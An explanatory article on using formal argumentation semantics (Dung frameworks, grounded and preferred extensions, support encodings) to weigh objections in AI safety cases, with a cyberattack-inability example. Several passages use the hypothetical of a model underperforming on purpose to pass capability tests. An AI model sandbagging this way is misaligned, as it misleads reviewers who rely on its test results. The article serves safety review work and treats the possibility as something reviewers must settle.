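# Formal argumentation semantics for structuring disagreement in AI safety cases

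## What a safety case contains and what reviewers dispute

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, military equipment and aircraft, and since 2024 AI developers and government researchers have been working out how to write them for advanced AI models. Formal argumentation is a field of logic and computer science that represents a dispute as a graph of arguments, some of which attack others, and computes which arguments can be accepted. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave the field its standard theory in 1995. The field becomes relevant when people disagree about a safety case. For example, a developer claims that a system is safe, a reviewer finds a fault in the reasoning, and the developer replies. Someone then has to decide whether the original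 claim can still be accepted.

Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any property, such as security. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) ties every such case to "a defined application in a defined environment". This restriction matters for AI because an argument that a model is safe behind a company's own interface, where staff can watch its use and cut off a customer, does not carry over to the same model once anyone can download it.

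### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The UK Ministry of Defence later wrote them into its standards, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In these industries, a safety case is a document that engineers start when development starts and keep revising until they take the system out of service.

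The older way to assure safety was to investigate accidents and prescribe practices to prevent them from happening again. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that this backward-looking approach does little to anticipate new kinds of failure, which come to dominate as systems grow more complex and less like their predecessors. Commercial aviation has moved partly away from this approach. Its guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178C, list 71 objectives that developers must meet for the most critical programs, but don't explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software good enough. Michael Holloway of NASA has since reconstructed the guidelines' implicit argument. A safety case requires the developer to supply that explanation along with the evidence.

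### A small case in two notations

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. This is an inability argument, a claim that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. Suppose also that testers gave the model forty attempts to break into a simulated company network, and it failed every time. The safety case has five parts.

- **C1**, the main claim: the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.
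- **A1**, an argument step: a serious attack takes at least the skills that the test network demands, so a model that cannot break into the test network cannot carry out a serious attack.
- **C2**, a subclaim: the model cannot break into the test network.
- **A2**, an argument step: forty failures in forty attempts are enough to show that it cannot.
- **E1**, the evidence: the testers' report.

A claim is a statement that needs justifying. Evidence is the observation or document that the reasoning is ultimately based on, and an argument step is the reasoning that leads from evidence or lower-level claims to a higher-level claim. Large cases repeat this pattern over many levels. They need not form a tree, since one test report may support several claims.

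Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, and two notations are in wide use. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. A claim in GSN is a "goal" and sits in a rectangle, an argument step is a "strategy" and sits in a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence is a "solution" and sits in a circle. Arrows run downward, from each claim to whatever supports it. With brackets standing in for the shapes, the fragment looks like this:

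```
[ C1  goal ]        The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack
      |             (context: "serious" = able to shut down a
      |              large company)
      v
/ A1  strategy /    Argue from failure on the test network
      |
      v
[ C2  goal ]        The model cannot break into the test network
      |
      v
( E1  solution )    Report: forty attempts, no break-ins
```

The consultancy Adelard developed the other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. Claims go in ellipses, arguments in rounded boxes and evidence in rectangles, and the arrows run upward, from the support to the claim:

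```
( C1  claim )       The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack
      ^
      |
[ A1  argument ]    A serious attack takes at least the skills that
      ^             the test network demands, so a model that fails
      |             there cannot carry one out
( C2  claim )       The model cannot break into the test network
      ^
      |
[ A2  argument ]    Forty failures in forty attempts are enough to
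      ^             show that it cannot
      |
[ E1  evidence ]    Report: forty attempts, no break-ins
```

The shapes and arrows matter less than the habits that go with them. Rushby finds that CAE puts more stress on justifying each step, so the text attached to a step can be long, while GSN puts more stress on structure, so that a reader can follow the main argument from the diagram. This stress on structure can let reasoning go missing. In the GSN version of the fragment, the evidence connects straight to C2, and the reasoning in A2, that forty attempts are enough, no longer appears. An author can attach a justification in GSN, but the diagram doesn't look incomplete without one. CAE authors can skip a step too. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published CAE template for AI because it rests a claim about cyberattacks directly on evidence.

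A2 is also an example of a step that falls short of proof. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of breaking in on each independent attempt would still fail forty times in a row about 13% of the time. Logicians call a step inductive when its premises give strong reason to believe the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and deductive when true premises guarantee it. Safety cases contain many inductive steps because nobody can test every circumstance a system will meet.

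### Who writes a case and what a reviewer decides

The organisation that builds or operates the system normally writes the safety case, since it holds the evidence. In an industry with a regulator, the regulator's staff review the case before they allow the system to operate. SCSC addresses its guidance to the owners, authors, readers and approvers of an argument, who may all work for the same company.

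Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Every reviewer must ultimately decide whether the argument justifies releasing the system or continuing to train it. This requires checking whether the evidence is accurate, whether each step supports its claim, and whether the case omits anything relevant. Rushby separates two difficulties. The first is tracing how an acknowledged doubt about one element affects the whole argument, so that the reviewer can tell whether the case is still good enough or needs more evidence or a different rationale. The second is human fallibility, especially confirmation bias, the tendency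 to look for and believe whatever supports a view one already holds. A team that has spent months building a model and its safety case is badly placed to notice flaws in either.

Logic provides a test for deductive arguments, since a sound one is a proof. According to Rushby, inductive arguments have no generally accepted equivalent. He also complains that some aspects of what a GSN or CAE diagram means are undefined or depend on the software that drew it. Two competent reviewers can therefore agree that a diagram contains a particular flaw but disagree about whether the top claim is still supported, with no rule to settle the question.

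### Three places to object

Assurance engineers use the word "defeater" for a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added support for "dialectic" arguments, which let authors show these challenges in the diagram. A defeater's effect depends on which part of the case it challenges, and the argumentation literature has a verb for each kind of challenge.

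To **rebut** is to attack a conclusion. For example, a security firm might report that the same model took control of a replica of a real client's network. The report is an argument for the opposite of C1, even if it doesn't mention the developer's tests and the developer described them accurately.

To **undercut** an argument is to attack the step that leads to its conclusion. For example, a reviewer observes that the testers gave the model one afternoon per attempt, whereas real intruders work for weeks and buy stolen passwords. The reviewer accepts that the model failed on the test network, and has no evidence that it could succeed against a real company. They still reject A1, because failing the test is poor grounds for concluding that the model would fail in a real attack.

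To **undermine** is to attack a premise. An engineer checks the server logs and finds that the connection to the test network dropped in half of the attempts. The report counts forty fair attempts, but there were only twenty. The error is in E1, and it would remain even if every step above E1 were flawless.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Broken test runs can be repeated in a day or two. If the test was too short or too easy on the defenders, someone has to design a better one, because repeating the old one will not help. The security firm's report is the most serious objection because it gives a positive reason to think the model is dangerous. If the reviewer and the engineer had been the only objectors, C1 might still have been true, and the developer would merely have failed to show it.

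The subclaim C2 is both the conclusion of step A2 and a premise of step A1. If someone produced a recording of the model breaking into the test network, it would rebut C2 and, because C1 rests on C2, also remove the support for C1. Much of the difficulty in judging a large case comes from tracing such effects upward through many levels.

### Frontier AI practice in late 2026

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates mostly from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., October 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for a cyber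 inability argument, which claims that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

The claim in the example has become hard to make for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's framework. A developer in that position has to argue that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm, because it can no longer argue that the model is unable to do harm. Anthropic was making this kind of argument in the same month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company maintained it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report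 were followed.

OpenAI published early guidelines for training models, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. The company wants structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that arguments about AI models can easily be made as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

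Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes the review procedure. The documentation must cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it in secure test environments, and monitoring it as it runs. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

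This is a serious attempt to build disagreement into the process, and the dissent report is meant to counter confirmation bias. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect internally when it published them. The people who write, criticise and approve the case also all work for the company, so much depends on the auditors. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a former co-lead of its safety cases programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

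Later statements from OpenAI deal more with safeguards than with the form of the argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes layers of protection that include sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and defences against misuse after release. According to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should lie or what would count as passing the check. Developers also face a growing number of legal duties in addition to these voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI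 law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

A rule that the training team must respond to dissent does not settle whether the response is good enough. Suppose the dissent report on the cyberattack case raises two objections, the dropped connections and the short attempts. The team repeats the twenty broken runs, the model fails them all, and the team reports this in its reply. The reply answers the first objection but not the second, and it may have faults of its own. A leader with a veto must then work out whether to accept C2 and C1. This takes a minute with two objections and one reply, but a full case may contain hundreds of claims, with objections to many of them and objections to those objections. A formal semantics is a rule that is meant to determine, from the graph of attacks between arguments, which claims can still be accepted given everything said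 for and against them.

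## How Dung's frameworks decide which arguments stand

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government can't negotiate with the second speaker's government because it doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise his either, so neither has won yet. The first then calls the second speaker's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins because nobody has answered his accusation, even though he hasn't shown that it is true.

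An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. Each argument is a whole piece of reasoning, including its evidence and conclusion, but the framework treats it as a single point. It doesn't represent an argument's content or strength, whether an attack rebuts, undercuts or undermines, or whether one argument supports another. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, warn against treating such a framework as a complete account of argumentation. Someone has to construct the arguments and attacks beforehand, and work out afterwards which conclusions follow from the accepted arguments.

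### A dispute over a low score

The case of the model that failed to break into the test network can become a dispute with six arguments. Each letter stands for a whole argument.

- **A**: The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, since it scored low on the tests.
- **B**: The testers drew out too little of the model's ability.
- **C**: A second team with better methods got the same scores.
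- **D**: The model may have underperformed on purpose.
- **E**: A check for deliberate underperformance found no sign of it.
- **F**: The check is unreliable.

B and D attack A, C attacks B, and E attacks D. E and F attack each other because the people who ran the check say it works and a critic says it doesn't. Neither side has offered anything further.

```
C ---> B ---> A <--- D <--- E <--> F
```

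### Which sets can stand together

A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another member or itself. The set {B, D, F} is conflict-free, and could represent the position of a critic who raises every objection at once. But it leaves B undefended, because C attacks B and nothing in the set attacks C.

A set S **defends** an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. (Dung calls X "acceptable with respect to" S.) The set {C, E} defends A because C attacks B and E attacks D. Every set, even the empty one, defends an argument that has no attackers, such as C.

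A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all of its members. {B, D, F} is not admissible, but {D, F} is, because E is the only argument that attacks D or F, and F attacks E. Of the 64 possible sets of the six arguments, nine are admissible, including the empty set, which is admissible in every framework.

The **characteristic function** takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends. Dung writes it as F, but since F already names an argument here, call it Def:

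Def(S) = {X in AR : S defends X}

For example, Def({C, E}) = {A, C, E}, so anyone who accepts C and E also has grounds to accept A. A conflict-free set S is admissible exactly when Def(S) contains every argument in S. Dung uses these ideas to define four kinds of extension, which are sets of arguments that someone may accept together.

| Semantics | What counts as an extension | Extensions in the example |
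|---|---|---|
| Complete | A conflict-free set with S = Def(S), so that it contains exactly what it defends | {C}, {A, C, E}, {C, D, F} |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension, which is also the smallest set with S = Def(S) | {C} |
| Preferred | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | {A, C, E}, {C, D, F} |
| Stable | A conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | {A, C, E}, {C, D, F} |

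Dung proved that every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Some frameworks have no stable extension, and the simplest of these frameworks consists of one argument that attacks itself.

He also proved that the four semantics agree whenever the graph contains no endless chain of attackers. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2020) notes that a finite graph meets this condition when it has no cycles. In a finite graph, the choice of semantics therefore matters only when arguments attack each other in a circle, as E and F do. The standard example is the "Nixon diamond". Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either, so the grounded extension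 is empty, while each argument on its own forms a preferred extension.

### Labels and the grounded procedure

The same results come out of a labelling, which is often easier to do by hand. Every argument gets one of three labels:

- **in** if and only if all its attackers are out, which includes the case where it has none;
- **out** if and only if at least one of its attackers is in;
- **undecided** in all other cases.

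Each labelling that obeys these rules matches one complete extension, whose members are the arguments labelled "in". The grounded labelling marks as few arguments "in" and as many "undecided" as the rules allow. A preferred labelling marks as many "in" as possible, and a stable labelling marks none "undecided".

Baroni and colleagues describe a procedure that builds the grounded labelling in rounds:

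1. Label as in every unlabelled argument whose attackers are all out. In the first round, these are the arguments that have no attackers.
2. Label as out every argument that a newly labelled in argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until a round adds no labels.
4. Label everything that remains as undecided.

In the example, only C has no attackers, so C is in and B, which it attacks, is out. The second round adds no labels because A still has an unlabelled attacker, D, whose label depends on E, and E and F depend on each other. The procedure stops with A, D, E and F undecided, so the grounded extension is {C}. The function Def gives the same answer, since Def(∅) = {C} and Def({C}) = {C}.

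There are two preferred extensions, one for each side of the dispute about the check. If E is in, then F and D are out, so both of A's attackers are out and A is in. This gives {A, C, E}. If F is in, then E is out, D is in and A is out, which gives {C, D, F}. The choice between them depends on whether the check for underperformance is any good, and nothing in the graph settles that.

The result depends on how someone draws the graph. A reviewer might decide that F attacks E but E does not attack F, because a clean result from a check is not evidence that the check works. F then has no attackers, so F is in, E is out, D is in and A is out. The developer's claim, previously undecided, is now rejected under every semantics.

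### Reinstatement

Suppose the arguments were added in alphabetical order, and we now add a seventh. **G** is the argument that an outside laboratory independently validated the check. G attacks F, and nothing attacks G. The table shows the grounded label of A after each addition.

| New argument | Attacks it adds | Label of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | in |
| B | B on A | out |
| C | C on B | in |
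| D | D on A | out |
| E | E on D | in |
| F | E and F on each other | undecided |
| G | G on F | in |

An argument is reinstated when it returns to acceptance once all its attackers are out, and this happens to A three times here. In the final graph, the first round labels C and G as in, and B and F as out. The second round labels E as in and D as out. Both of A's attackers are then out, so the third round labels A as in, and the grounded extension is {A, C, E, G}. This is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, even though E and F attack each other. So the semantics can give different results when a graph has a cycle, but they don't have to. E, F and G form the same pattern as Dung's example of the quarrel between the two countries, with G in the place of the charge of terrorism.

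In classical deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, illustrates the difference with a dispute over whether newspapers may report a politician's illness. One speaker argues that they may not, because a person's health is private. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister and the illness might affect her work, which makes it a public matter. The first then argues that it probably won't affect her work, and that privacy takes priority in such cases. The original conclusion is warranted, then unwarranted, then warranted again, although neither speaker withdraws a premise. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic.

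A safety case should work in the same way, because new objections and evidence keep arriving after approval, and someone has to recompute the labels each time. The label "in" doesn't show that anyone has examined an argument closely. After all the objections and replies, A has the same label it had at the start, when nobody had examined it. Whether people's trust in A recovers as completely is a separate, empirical question. G may also be in only because nobody has yet looked into the outside laboratory's methods.

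### Which semantics suits a safety decision

A reviewer who uses preferred or stable semantics may get several extensions but still has to reach one verdict. Two standard criteria are used for this. An argument is **credulously accepted** if it belongs to at least one extension, and **sceptically accepted** if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, A, C, D, E and F in the six-argument graph are credulously accepted, and only C is also sceptically accepted.

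Researchers have not agreed on a best semantics, and Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin suggest in *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (2011) that the question may be ill-posed, since different uses call for different rules. For reasoning with imperfect rules of thumb, they regard the choice among several mainstream options as partly a matter of taste. Preferred semantics suits people who want to conclude as much as possible, and grounded semantics suits those who want to conclude as little as possible. The choice is more than a matter of taste when deciding whether to release an AI model, because holding back a harmless model for another month of tests costs time and money, while releasing a dangerous one may do irreversible harm.

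This rules out credulous acceptance as a standard for approval. A would pass, but so would D, the argument that the model may have underperformed on purpose. A developer who needs only one coherent position on which the model is safe can usually find one. Credulous acceptance is more useful for judging objections. D and F each belong to an admissible set, so the developer hasn't eliminated them. B belongs to none, so reviewers can set it aside.

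Stable semantics is also unsuitable, because a conflict in one part of a graph can leave the whole graph with no stable extension. Suppose the safety case adds three measuring tools, and the results from each imply that the next is miscalibrated, in a circle. No stable extension can contain a coherent verdict on the three tools, so the graph has no stable extension, even if the tools have no connection with A. Baroni and colleagues reject stable semantics for reasoning with rules of thumb because a problem in one part of the information should not affect unrelated parts. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, point out that when there are no stable extensions, every argument counts as sceptically accepted under the standard definition, because no extension leaves it out. Software that applied this definition literally would report both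 that the model is incapable and that it may be hiding its abilities. Requiring that at least one extension exists prevents this.

Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is a more serious alternative to grounded semantics. The two give the same answer in the six-argument graph but can differ on other graphs. For example, a model might get an alarmingly high score on one test, and a reviewer might cite this against the developer's claim that the model is incapable. One engineer replies that the test questions had leaked into the training data. Another replies that the data were clean and a grading bug inflated the score. The two explanations attack each other, and each also attacks the reviewer's objection. Under grounded semantics, all four arguments are undecided. But each preferred extension contains the developer's claim and one of the explanations, so the claim is sceptically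 accepted. Baroni and colleagues call this pattern "floating" acceptance.

Before a release, it seems better to leave the claim undecided and find out what produced the score. There is a reasonable case for accepting the claim, since the score is no sign of ability whichever engineer is right. But both could be wrong, and their disagreement suggests that nobody understands the score yet.

Grounded semantics also rules out circular defences. In the preferred extension {A, C, E}, only E defends E against F. No argument in a grounded extension depends on itself, because every defence traces back to unattacked arguments. With G in the graph, an auditor can trace why A stands. C defeats B and E defeats D, and E stands because G defeats F. An auditor who doubts the result can check C and G.

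#### Who carries the burden

Suppose a company approves a model only if the main safety claim is in the grounded extension. The developer then has to answer every objection, and the company refuses the model if the dispute is left undecided. It seems right to put this burden on the developer, who has the model, the data and the money for further tests.

Grounded semantics is only part of the rule that sets the burden, though. A and D are both undecided, so a company that stopped a release only when D was in would release the model on the same graph under the same semantics. Someone has to choose which argument must be in, because the graph doesn't determine this. Paulino-Passos and Toni build the choice into a model of legal reasoning by treating the presumption of innocence as an argument. The outcome is "not guilty" if that argument is in the grounded extension and "guilty" otherwise. It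 would be alarming if an undecided argument could lead to a guilty verdict, but this can't happen as long as past cases with identical facts never have different outcomes, because the model's graphs then have no cycles. Safety reviewers have no guarantee that their own graphs will be free of cycles.

#### What one deadlock can do

The main objection to the cautious rule is that a single unresolved mutual attack can block approval. In the example, two teams have tested the model and a third group has checked for deliberate underperformance, yet one person's assertion that the check is unreliable is enough to leave A undecided. Such objections are easy to make, and most methods for testing AI models can be disputed. Applied strictly, the rule might block every approval. Refusing approval is also not always the safe option. If the case concerns an improved monitoring system, a delay leaves the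 weaker one in place.

Some of this blocking is useful. A is in under one complete labelling and out under another, depending on how E and F are labelled. Reviewers can see from this that they should investigate the check, and that a third round of capability tests would be a waste of effort. An independent validation such as G would end the deadlock.

Reviewers can also limit unsupported objections by requiring reasons for F before adding it to the graph. Or they can remove F's attack because they judge the evidence for E to be stronger than the evidence for F, much as the priority argument settled Prakken's newspaper dispute. Either way, reviewers make part of the decision when they draw the graph, so they should record their reasons at that point.

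Ideal semantics is slightly more permissive and helps in a few cases. It accepts the **ideal extension**, the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains. This set always includes the grounded extension and sometimes other arguments. Suppose a critic cites one of a test suite's own reports to argue that none of the suite's reports can be trusted, so the objection attacks itself. If the objection and the developer's claim also attack each other, grounded semantics leaves the claim undecided, while ideal semantics accepts it. This seems a clear improvement, but it doesn't resolve the dispute between E and F, where the ideal extension is still {C}.

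On balance, grounded semantics is the best default for claims whose failure could be catastrophic. It works best if a named person decides what to do when a label is undecided. That person may approve the model anyway and has to write down why. For smaller risks, the delays may outweigh the benefits. Grounded semantics also accounts only for objections that someone has raised, so if the graph contains only A, then A is labelled in.

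### How much computation this takes

The grounded procedure is fast. Every round except the last labels at least one argument, so there can be at most one more round than there are arguments. For a case with 300 arguments and 1,000 attacks, a simple program that examines every attack in every round needs at most about 300,000 steps, which takes a fraction of a second. The problem is solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

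Most questions about the other semantics are harder. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For instance, one admissible set that contains A is enough to prove that A is credulously accepted under preferred semantics. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. Most experts believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, but nobody has proved it.

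| Semantics | Is A in at least one extension? | Is A in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

The class Π₂ᵖ is one level higher, where even checking a proposed counterexample is hard. To show that some preferred extension leaves A out, one has to find an admissible set without A and prove that it isn't contained in any larger one. Wallner (2014), in *Complexity results and algorithms for argumentation*, calls it a "harsh reality" that almost all reasoning tasks for these frameworks are intractable.

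These are worst-case results, and they probably matter little for a safety case with a few hundred arguments. The difficulty comes from cycles, so a program doesn't have to try all of the about 10⁹⁰ possible sets of 300 arguments, which would be impossible. For example, if a graph's only cycles are ten mutual attacks, a program can pick one argument from each of the ten pairs and try all three labels on it, which makes 59,049 combinations. Each combination fixes the labels of all the other arguments, and the program discards the combinations that break the rules. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds.

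For more complex graphs, Dvorak, Jarvisalo and colleagues (2014) used SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, to do the hard part of the computation. In their first experiments, this approach outperformed existing systems. Computing time could become a constraint if software generated thousands of objections and many of them attacked each other in long cycles. But it is a poor reason to choose one semantics over another for a graph that people have written and can still read.

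## Writing a safety case as an argument graph

In a safety case, evidence supports claims and those claims support other claims, but Dung's frameworks contain only attacks. This mismatch didn't arise in the dispute over the low test score because each argument was a complete piece of reasoning that included its evidence. A GSN diagram puts claims and evidence in separate boxes, so someone who starts from one must decide how to handle the arrows between them.

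The simplest translation turns every box into an argument and every recorded objection into an attack, and drops the support arrows. For the model that failed to break into the test network, this gives five arguments (C1, A1, C2, A2 and E1) and no attacks, so all five are in. C1 and C2 stay in even if the developer deletes E1, the testers' report, because nothing attacks them. C1 would stay in even if the developer deleted everything else. A critic who proved that the report was a forgery wouldn't change the label of C1, since no path leads from E1 to C1.

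### Turning support into attacks

The repair needs only Dung's theory. For each premise Q of a claim P, we add an auxiliary argument N(Q), meaning "Q is not established". N(Q) attacks P, and Q attacks N(Q). Each premise then supports the claim by removing a doubt that would otherwise defeat it. In *Attack-Defence Frameworks*, Gabbay, Horne and colleagues describe this construction as the usual way for argumentation researchers to eliminate support relations.

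In the example, C1 rests on C2 and the argument step A1, and C2 rests on E1 and the argument step A2. Every arrow below is an attack. Where two lines meet, each is a separate attack.

```
E1 --> N(E1) --+
               +--> C2 --> N(C2) --+
A2 --> N(A2) --+                   +--> C1
                    A1 --> N(A1) --+
```

To see why this works, write the labels as numbers, with in = 1, undecided = 0 and out = −1. (These are only names for the labels, not degrees of confidence.) The labelling rules then say that an argument's label is the lowest of the negated labels of its attackers, or 1 if it has none. N(Q) has one attacker, Q, so its label is the negative of Q's. If P has premises Q₁, …, Qₙ and objections O₁, …, Oₘ, then

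label(P) = min{ label(Q₁), …, label(Qₙ), −label(O₁), …, −label(Oₘ) }

So P is in exactly when every premise is in and every objection is out. If any premise is out, P is out. This holds in every complete labelling, and therefore under grounded, preferred and stable semantics.

The encoding still needs a rule for claims with no premises. Such a claim gets no N nodes, so it would be accepted, which was the original problem. To prevent this, we give every unsupported claim an attacker, "nobody has supported this claim", that nothing attacks. Evidence and argument steps don't get one, so they are accepted until someone challenges them.

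We can use this graph to settle the question about the dissent report. The first objection, about dropped connections, attacks E1. The second, about short attempts, attacks A1. The team's reply about the repeated runs attacks the first objection. The reply, the second objection and A2 have no attackers, so the grounded procedure accepts them first. The first objection and A1 are then out. E1 is in, so C2 is in. N(A1) is also in because its only attacker is out, and N(A1) defeats C1. The developer has shown that the model can't break into the test network, but not that it can't carry out a serious attack.

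Labelling C1 "out" doesn't mean that it is false. C1 would also be out if the security firm's report about the replica network went unanswered. To distinguish an unproven claim from one there is reason to reject, the graph needs an argument for the opposite of C1. If C1 is out and no such argument is in, C1 is unproven. If such an argument is in, there is an undefeated reason to think the model is dangerous.

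Gabbay and colleagues object to the encoding itself. In their example, a strong password supports a system's access control. One can draw this as the password attacking a dictionary attack, in which an intruder tries common words. But the password does nothing to the intruder and only makes the system harder to break, so they would rather keep support as a separate relation. The same concern applies to a safety case. N(E1) is a bookkeeping node that nobody asserted, whereas an engineer found the dropped connections in a log. Software that uses the encoding should hide the N nodes from reviewers, or at least mark them, so that nobody mistakes them for real objections.

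### Joint and alternative support

Suppose a second team also tests the model and writes a report, E2. If C2 needs both reports, it gets two attackers, N(E1) and N(E2). If either report would be enough, C2 gets one shared attacker, "neither report is established", which both E1 and E2 attack. The shared node is labelled out if at least one report is labelled in. Joint support therefore takes the lowest label among the premises, and alternative support takes the highest. When two lines of argument each have several premises, each line gets its own node, which is attacked by the N nodes for its premises, and both line nodes attack the shared node.

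GSN makes it easy to misstate how a claim's supports combine. According to SCSC, when two strategies support one goal, both are required, and several pieces of evidence for a goal likewise form an "indivisible combination". Under a literal translation, adding a second test report to strengthen the case makes it more fragile, because a critic can then defeat C2 by discrediting either report. Most authors probably don't intend this. Before anyone computes labels, the author has to state whether each claim needs all its supports or only one of them. Neither encoding can express that two reports justify more confidence than one.

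A large safety case with many authors may also contain circular support by accident, although the GSN standard forbids a goal from supporting itself, even indirectly. If P rests only on Q and Q rests only on P, the encoding produces a cycle of four attacks: P attacks N(P), which attacks Q, which attacks N(Q), which attacks P. Grounded semantics leaves all four undecided. Preferred semantics has an extension that contains both P and Q, so it allows two claims to be accepted together when their only support is each other.

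### Three readings of support

A bipolar argumentation framework adds support to the theory directly instead of encoding it as attacks. It consists of a set of arguments and two relations between them, attack and support. Researchers disagree about what support should mean, and have three main readings of it. The table applies each reading to a single support link, from the report E1 to the claim C2.

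| Reading | Rule | If E1 falls | If C2 falls | A claim with no supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Whoever accepts E1 must accept C2 | C2 may stand | E1 must go | may be accepted |
| Necessary | Whoever accepts C2 must accept E1 | C2 falls | E1 may stand | may be accepted |
| Evidential | C2 needs a chain of support that starts from evidence | C2 falls, unless another chain reaches it | E1 may stand | rejected |

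The deductive reading sounds closest to GSN, whose standard defines a support link as an assertion that the lower elements are sufficient to establish the higher one. But this reading gives bad results for inductive steps. *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three arguments, in which z supports y and x attacks y. Let z be the report of forty failures, y the claim that the model can't break into the test network, and x a recording of the model doing so on the forty-first attempt. The sensible conclusion is that the report and the recording are both accurate and the claim is false. But under the paper's deductive-style semantics, accepting the report requires accepting the claim, which conflicts with the recording. The only admissible sets are the empty set and {x}, and there is no complete extension.

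Every Dung framework has a complete extension, so Ulbricht and colleagues conclude that their semantics has no translation into Dung's. This doesn't count against the "not established" encoding, which expresses a different relation. That encoding makes premises necessary, as in the second reading, and its rule for unsupported claims adds the main requirement of the third.

The evidential reading fits safety cases best. It also applies to attackers, so an objection with no evidence behind it can't defeat anything, which addresses the worry that a bare assertion could block an approval. Similarly, under the GSN standard, a counter-argument is complete only once someone has developed it and provided evidence. Reviewers will often notice a gap long before they have evidence that it matters, so a good process would record the doubt and assign someone to investigate it.

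Support adds little to worst-case computational complexity. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Bipolar Argumentation*, Karamlou, Čyras and Toni (2019) studied a formalism that covers several interpretations of support and proved that questions about admissible and preferred extensions fall into the same complexity classes as in Dung's theory.

### Objections to links

Since 2021, the GSN standard has allowed a challenge to target any element of a diagram, any link between elements, or any other challenge. In Dung's theory, attacks can target only arguments. Some extensions let attacks target other attacks, but turning the link into an argument gives the same result in a plain graph.

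Suppose the developer accepts that the security firm's report is accurate but argues that it doesn't count against C1, because the firm gave the model an administrator's password. We can represent this by adding an argument L, "the report counts against C1", which attacks C1. L rests on the report, so it gets an N node in the usual way, and the developer's reply attacks L. The report is then in and L is out, so L's attack on C1 fails. Without L, the reply would have to attack the report, and the graph would show the report as rejected even though the developer accepts it as accurate.

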